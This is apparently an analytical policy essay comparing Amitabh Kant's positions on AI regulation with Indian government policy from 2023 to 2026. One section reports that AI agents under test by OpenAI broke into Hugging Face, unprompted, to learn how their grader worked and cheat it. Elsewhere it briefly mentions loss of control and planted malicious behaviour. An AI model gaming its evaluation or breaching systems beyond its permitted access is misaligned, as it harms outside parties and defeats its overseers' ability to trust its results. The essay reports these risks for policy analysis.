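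This is hard to reconcile with his other arguments, because it would be a binding national rule that India adopted alone. In one respect it would be stricter than the GDPR, which lets companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions. A small Indian startup that uses a foreign model over the internet would have to stop until the developer opened servers in India. Kant expects the rule to attract investment and protect privacy, and it might do both. But if he supports it for those reasons, he accepts that a large enough benefit can justify a heavy duty. Sen would rather attract data centres through India's low construction costs, about $7 per watt of capacity against $10 in the United States, than through requirements to keep data in the country.

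### From building models to using them

By the summer of 2026 Kant had lowered his ambitions for Indian models. In July he said that India did not have to build the biggest models or lead in every part of the AI supply chain, and that it should pick some "nodes", such as talent, data and data centres that run on renewable energy. In August he acknowledged that the world of large language models "might be over" for newcomers because China and the United States were so far ahead, and said that India should push for applications. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, similarly predicted in October that India would lead in how AI reaches people on a large scale, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026).

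The change was partial. At the launch in 2025 Kant had already said that the winners of the AI race would be those who democratise AI, not those who build expensive models. In February 2026 he still wanted countries of the Global South to build models on their own data, and a modest model that works well in Maithili would satisfy both positions. But in April 2025 he had told India not to settle for the application layer, and sixteen months later he recommended it.

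The new position is more realistic. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) had warned that self-reliance is difficult because every AI system has its own supply chain, with many companies in it. The new position also fits his development argument better, since a farmer does not care whether the model behind the helpline is the largest in the world. But it leaves India dependent on foreign developers, which he had spent 2025 warning against. He takes comfort in the almost $200 billion of data centres that he says companies will build in India, but hosting the servers does not give the country control of the model, just as the location of the servers would not have stopped Microsoft from suspending Nayara's account.

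### Frontier safety

A country that relies on other countries' frontier models also has to think about what those models might do. People who work on frontier safety have three main concerns. The first is loss of control, in which developers cannot stop or correct an AI system that pursues aims they did not intend. The second is cyberattack, because a capable model can find and exploit software flaws faster and more cheaply than people can. The third is biological misuse, in which a model helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. All three could harm people who have never used AI.

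No statement by Kant on any of these has turned up. Besides fake news and privacy, his 2023 speech in Goa mentioned discrimination and "new risks to online safety", PTI reported, and his call for early warning of "imminent threats" was broad enough to cover almost any risk. He came closest in the October 2025 column, where he wrote that advanced models need clear records of where their data comes from, to prevent "hidden malicious behaviour that could emerge at critical moments". Such records could help an investigator find out whether somebody had planted bad data in a model, but they would be less useful against behaviour that a model picks up because its training rewards it. Kant was also arguing for building Indian models, not raising a worry about AI in general.

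Kant may think these risks are real even though he does not discuss them. He mostly speaks to business and development audiences, who ask him about other things. But others were discussing the risks publicly. Two days after Kant's session at the February summit, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named autonomous behaviour, misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement as challenges in which India had a central role, according to Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026).

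Kant's priorities are defensible. Politicians have limited time, and an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the British government had centred its AI summit on safety rather than on democracy or privacy. Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that India is not yet pushing the AI frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026). For example, a faulty model that causes a family to lose its ration does immediate harm.

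### What the Hugging Face break-in means for India

*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. OpenAI had set the agents nearly 900 security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had solved before. The roughly 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them worked together on the break-in, which took around five days. Their goal was to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could cheat it more convincingly. No human told them to do this. OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to get a full picture, and Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

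The break-in suggests that India is exposed to the risks of foreign frontier models because its computers are on the internet, whether or not it uses the models. Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer, and the agents were still in testing. An Indian bank or hospital could have been the victim even if nobody in India had ever used an OpenAI product, so neither refusing foreign models nor regulating how Indian companies use them would have protected it. A critic of Kant could say that a country imports the risks of the foreign models it uses, and using them does add some, such as an agent that misbehaves after a bank has given it access to customers' accounts.

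Kant could reply that safety duties belong with the developers' home states. Only the United States can easily send inspectors into an American laboratory or order it to monitor its training runs, and different testing rules in dozens of countries would add a lot of paperwork for little extra safety. This is a good argument about who should supervise training, but a less convincing reason for India to do nothing. California's law on reporting serious incidents was already in force when the agents broke in, and it did not prevent the attack. A home state also answers to its own voters and may be slow to warn a hospital in Patna.

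India could take several safety measures without inspecting AI laboratories. Ravindran and Joshi want independent checks on systems, different levels of access for different users, and mandatory incident reporting. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argues for a body that tests models for risk, and warns that without one, others will define safety for the developing world. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reports that after American companies signed a safety pact with their government, experts called for India to write its own rules on deepfakes and cyberattacks rather than copy the pact.

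India may also have some influence over the developers. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* argues that India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI companies because it supplies them with so many customers and so much talent and data. Kant starts from the same facts and asks for investment and local servers. He could also ask for safety information. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, suggests, for example, placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies with access to training systems and incident reports.

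The reply about home states also fits badly with Kant's own plans. If India had built the sovereign frontier models he wanted in 2025, it would have been a home state itself, with the same responsibility for supervision. His 2026 position only partly avoids this problem, because some of the data centres he welcomes could end up training foreign models or running large groups of agents, and the Indian government would then have the nearest inspectors.

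Sunil Mittal, the Bharti Airtel chairman, called for safeguards before an accident happens, a conclusion Kant has not drawn in public. Speaking at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum on 14 October 2026, Mittal gave as one reason that AI agents had been running "rogue", which he thought nobody should take lightly. He said governments were scrambling to work out how to secure their countries as they introduce AI everywhere, Rediff reported. The Indian government had begun to move in that direction six days earlier, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The IT minister promised a consultation paper on regulation with safety as its main subject, though he expected industry to take primary responsibility for the risks.

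## How his position compares with Indian government policy, 2023 to 2026

For most of the three and a half years before the minister's promise of October 2026, the Indian government agreed with Kant that the country did not need a general AI law. But it changed its position several times on what it wanted instead, and officials often disagreed about this.

### Mixed signals in 2023

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". This was consistent with what Kant said in Goa two months later. But Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, point out that at around the same time MeitY, the IT ministry, published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". The Act was supposed to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, India's main law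 on online services. The blueprint was not a bill, so the bank with the loan-screening system could not have learned its future duties from it. The idea was closer to what Kant had signed at NITI Aayog in 2021, when he endorsed compulsory practices for high-risk uses, than to what he was saying by 2023.

In June, the month of Kant's Goa speech, the ministry said it would regulate AI after all, to protect users from harm. GZERO Media's *Should India roll the dice on AI regulation* called this a flip-flop. At Britain's AI safety summit in November, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation with social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He and Kant probably had similar views on deepfakes and privacy, which Kant also counted as risks, but Chandrasekhar was more worried about regulating too late than about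 stopping innovation, the danger Kant had stressed in Goa.

### The G20 declaration

Kant had his most direct influence on a government text about AI in September 2023, when G20 leaders adopted the New Delhi declaration. In paragraph 61, they promised to pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach that maximizes the benefits" of AI and "takes into account the risks" of using it. They also reaffirmed their 2019 AI principles and promised to promote responsible AI for the United Nations' development goals.

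The rest of the paragraph is less favourable to Kant's case than the famous phrase. The leaders included regulation among the matters that "must be addressed" to make AI responsible, along with safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. They also agreed to discuss international governance further. A government that wanted a strict AI law could have signed this, and the EU, a G20 member, did so while it was negotiating the AI Act.

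There is good evidence that Kant wanted the pro-innovation wording in the leaders' text, but he may not have been its author. In June, according to Infinity Compliance, he told an audience of G20 auditors that member countries needed a pro-innovation approach that maximises the value of the technology. Three months later the leaders used nearly the same words in a text whose negotiation he ran, so he was in a position to get the phrase included. But Britain, another G20 member, had published a policy paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in March 2023. Mohanty and Sahu also find the same approach in a G20 ministerial declaration from India's presidency, so other officials may have settled the language before it reached the sherpas.

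Published accounts of the negotiation don't resolve this. Business Standard's *G20 from the backroom*, a review of Kant's book about the summit, praises his account of how the sherpas settled disputes over wording, but those disputes arose from geopolitical tensions. AI took up one of the 83 paragraphs Kant counted in the declaration. His duties as sherpa also covered many subjects. Shrivastava, Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2023), in *The Indian G20 Presidency*, reviewed the results of fifteen ministerial meetings, fourteen of which belonged to the part of the G20 that the sherpas run.

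His interests are easier to see in the paragraphs on digital public infrastructure, which he wants to copy for AI. The G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for such systems and India's plan to build a global repository of them. The Week's *How India scaled MTG20* (2025) highlights the chapter of Kant's book that presents this infrastructure as a democratic equaliser and explains how the Global South could adopt it. German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Summit* called the agreement a signature achievement for India, but said consensus on AI governance had "proved elusive". The leaders may have kept the term "pro-innovation" because it was vague enough for all of them to accept.

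### Two advisories in two weeks

On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory that Kant's argument plainly counts against. The ministry told online platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models or software to users on the Indian internet, according to Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. Platforms also had to make sure their systems did not permit bias or discrimination, and to take steps against deepfakes. The ministry wanted them to comply immediately and report what they had done. About a week earlier, Chandrasekhar had complained about an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave about the prime minister.

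The advisory was badly drafted. Every large language model makes mistakes, so a strict reader could call all of them unreliable. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that the ministry had not defined "untested", "significant" or "Indian Internet" either. A startup testing a farm-advice chatbot in Maithili could not tell from the text whether it needed permission, how to apply or how long an answer would take. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote that only large platforms would need permission and that startups were exempt, The Wire reported. The official notification did not include that exemption. He described the process as an "insurance policy" for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them.

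The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. The Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post if they take certain precautions, but it does not set up a licensing system for AI models. The government soon said that the document was an advisory, not a regulatory framework. Large platforms still had reason to comply, because refusing might have put their legal protection at risk.

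MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. It dropped the permission requirement and the status report but still expected immediate compliance with the rest, according to Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*. Platforms could now offer an under-tested model if they labelled its output as possibly unreliable. They still had to guard against bias and label synthetic content that could be used as misinformation. ISAS (2024), a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, interpreted the change as a move to self-regulation. Mohanty and Sahu attribute it to sharp criticism, much of it from people who feared the permission requirement would stifle startups.

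The second advisory was much closer to Kant's position. He does not appear to have commented on either, but his silence is weak evidence of his opinion, because he was still the prime minister's sherpa in March 2024 and a serving official would not normally attack a ministry's order in public. The episode supports his general argument, since a hurried rule with undefined terms frightened the small firms he wanted to protect. But the government corrected the rule in two weeks. An advisory is much easier to withdraw than a law, which is perhaps one reason the ministry chose it.

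### Disagreement inside the government

For their study, Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen people, including senior officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, and kept them all anonymous. They found that the government had "oscillated" since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening directly.

MeitY favoured a "light touch approach". One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory of 1 March had resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. This may be true, but no second source confirms it, and an official in an embarrassed ministry has a motive to blame somebody else. Others in government wanted the ministry to do more. A member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention" in a published report, and an official who worked on AI policy complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.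 Mohanty and Sahu expected the prime minister's office and the National Security Council's staff to strongly influence the outcome, because both can overrule a single ministry.

Kant's view was therefore shared by one faction within government, which included the lead ministry. It was also common outside government. None of the industry representatives in the study wanted a standalone AI law, and most civil society participants opposed a comprehensive one for the time being. But they did not all accept his reasons. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits companies already in the market. Academics who opposed a general law still wanted regulators to intervene where AI could cause irreversible harm or violate fundamental rights.

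The study also includes a table of thirteen risks. It lists market concentration and global inequality, which Kant talks about most, but also loss of control, AI-assisted biological weapons and superintelligence. Indian policy specialists were discussing frontier safety well before the government made it a priority.

### Guidelines first, then binding rules on deepfakes

In January 2025 MeitY published a draft report by a committee under the principal scientific adviser. The committee thought that existing laws already covered many harms from AI, including deepfakes, and that the government mainly needed to enforce them better. It proposed a group to coordinate the ministries and regulators, a technical secretariat to advise that group, a database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments from industry. Kant, who gave his warning about regulating alone in February 2025, would have found little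 to object to in these proposals.

The final *India AI Governance Guidelines* followed on 5 November 2025. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. This is probably the closest Indian policy has come to Kant's general view. The guidelines create no new duties for companies. According to Prokerala's summary, they recommend a governance group, an expert committee, an AI Safety Institute and a review of existing laws to find gaps in areas such as liability and copyright.

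On 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that a single AI law covering all sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It called its approach risk-based and relied on the Information Technology Act, data protection law and sector regulators. But it also listed bias, exclusion and a lack of transparency among AI's possible harms. A borrower refused a loan might experience all three, and voluntary guidelines give her no way to make the bank fix them.

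Prime Minister Narendra Modi had sounded stricter abroad. At the G20 summit in November 2025, he said that AI systems affecting human life, security or public trust "must be responsible and auditable", according to *PM's statement during the G20 Summit Session 3* from the Prime Minister's Office. He also said that humans must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. Audits only work if someone can require them, so his statement, taken literally, goes beyond the guidelines his government had published that month. Kant had left office by then and had no official role in either text. In February 2026, he reportedly supported human oversight in finance, which is compatible with both.

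On 10 February 2026 the government amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to regulate one kind of AI output in detail: realistic synthetic images, audio and video. Platforms whose tools create such content must label it clearly and embed data that helps trace its origin. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer by technical means. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful content after a court or government order. A company that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability, which gives these duties a force that the 2024 advisories lacked.

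The deepfake rules only partly fit Kant's view. He listed deepfakes as a danger in 2021 and fake news in 2023, and a rule aimed at one known harm is the kind of proportionate measure he has supported. The process was further from what he wants. The government gave companies ten days to prepare, while Kapoor and Kant had asked a month earlier for regulators to compare several options before acting. The three-hour deadline also favours large companies, which can afford overnight staff, and India did not wait for global agreement. Kant spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi three days before the rules took effect, but no comment by him on them has turned up. Delegates from more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the summit. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary, whereas India's deepfake rules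 are binding.

### The announcement of October 2026

By July 2026 the government was preparing broader rules. IANS reported that S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, said India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules", with guardrails that AI platforms must follow, but that regulation should not stifle innovation. He admitted that keeping the law in step with the technology was difficult and would take time. IANS also reported that India did not intend to copy either the EU's AI Act or the lighter approach that the United States had started with. Much of this resembles Kant's position, but Krishnan treated the speed of the technology as a problem for the people designing the law, while Kant had used it in Goa as a reason for less law. Krishnan was also coordinating with other countries without waiting for them all to agree, exchanging ideas with the EU and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative.

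At the launch of a World Bank report on 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the time had come to regulate AI (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026). He promised a consultation paper within 30 days that would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). His main example of AI's dangers was deepfakes. He also wanted the paper to cover skills and people whom AI might leave behind, two of Kant's favourite themes.

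Vaishnaw said that a law alone could not regulate AI and called for a "techno-legal" approach, in which software helps carry out the rules. For example, the government has been funding tools that detect deepfakes and reduce bias. A bank might have to run a bias-reduction tool on its loan-screening system and keep the results, though Vaishnaw did not propose this. Kant would probably like industry doing most of the work. He would also like the other announcements Vaishnaw made that day, including guaranteed use of GPUs for up to five years and a proposal to add another 10,000.

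Vaishnaw was more definite two weeks later, at the NDTV World Summit on 23 October, where he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law as well as additional regulation, EconoTimes reported. The government had told Parliament ten months earlier that no general law was needed, and he did not explain what had changed. He also asked the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, and said human oversight should cover all AI systems. Kant wants international rules too, but Vaishnaw was proposing a national law alongside them.

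The consultation paper was due by about 7 November but has not come out. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry attributed the delay to progress in the most capable models. The newspaper also mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption. Nobody outside the government therefore knows which systems the rules would cover, whether they would require audits, or whether they would come as a new act or more amendments to the old one. Even a paper about safety could lead to light duties, which would give Kant little to oppose.

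Kant could fairly cite the delay to support his claim that technology will always be ahead of government. But the ministry apparently decided that its proposals needed to take account of the improved models, and it has not given up on regulation.

Kant does not seem to have responded to the October announcement. His last known statements on AI policy, from July and August, were about where India should compete and how people should use the technology. He may have spoken since without attracting coverage, or he may want to read the proposals first.

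### Did he influence any of this?

Kant and the government agreed on much between 2023 and 2025, but that is weak evidence of his influence because many other people held the same view. MeitY had its own reasons for preferring light regulation, and companies had been lobbying for it, so the government could have arrived at the November 2025 guidelines even if Kant had never commented on AI.

The G20 declaration is the best candidate for a policy text that he influenced, because he led the negotiation. But it is a non-binding international text, and MeitY did not treat it as a constraint six months later, when it asked platforms to get permission for their models.

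Kant's clearest route to influence within India was NITI Aayog. The fairness and accountability principles in the 2025 guidelines resemble those in the 2021 papers, and the committee that wrote the guidelines presumably knew them. But staff wrote the chapters of those papers, and similar principles had appeared in many countries by then, so it would be more accurate to credit the institution than Kant. Of the parts of the 2021 papers that he personally endorsed, compulsory practices for high-risk uses would have affected companies most, but the guidelines did not make them a binding duty.

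The government may also have influenced Kant. In October 2024 he said that AI should improve human development "in place of creating LLMs", according to NDTV's *AI Is Inevitable, Will Bring In New Kinds Of Jobs*. In January 2025 Vaishnaw invited Indian companies to build large models with government support, and by April Kant was calling for sovereign frontier models. Alternatively, both men may have been reacting to DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry that January.

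The cases where the government went against Kant's advice are more informative than those where it agreed with him. It withdrew the March 2024 permission requirement after companies and startups complained, and nothing suggests that Kant played a part in the withdrawal. It kept the deepfake rules. In October 2026, sixteen months after he left office, it decided that India needed an AI law before the rest of the world had agreed on one.
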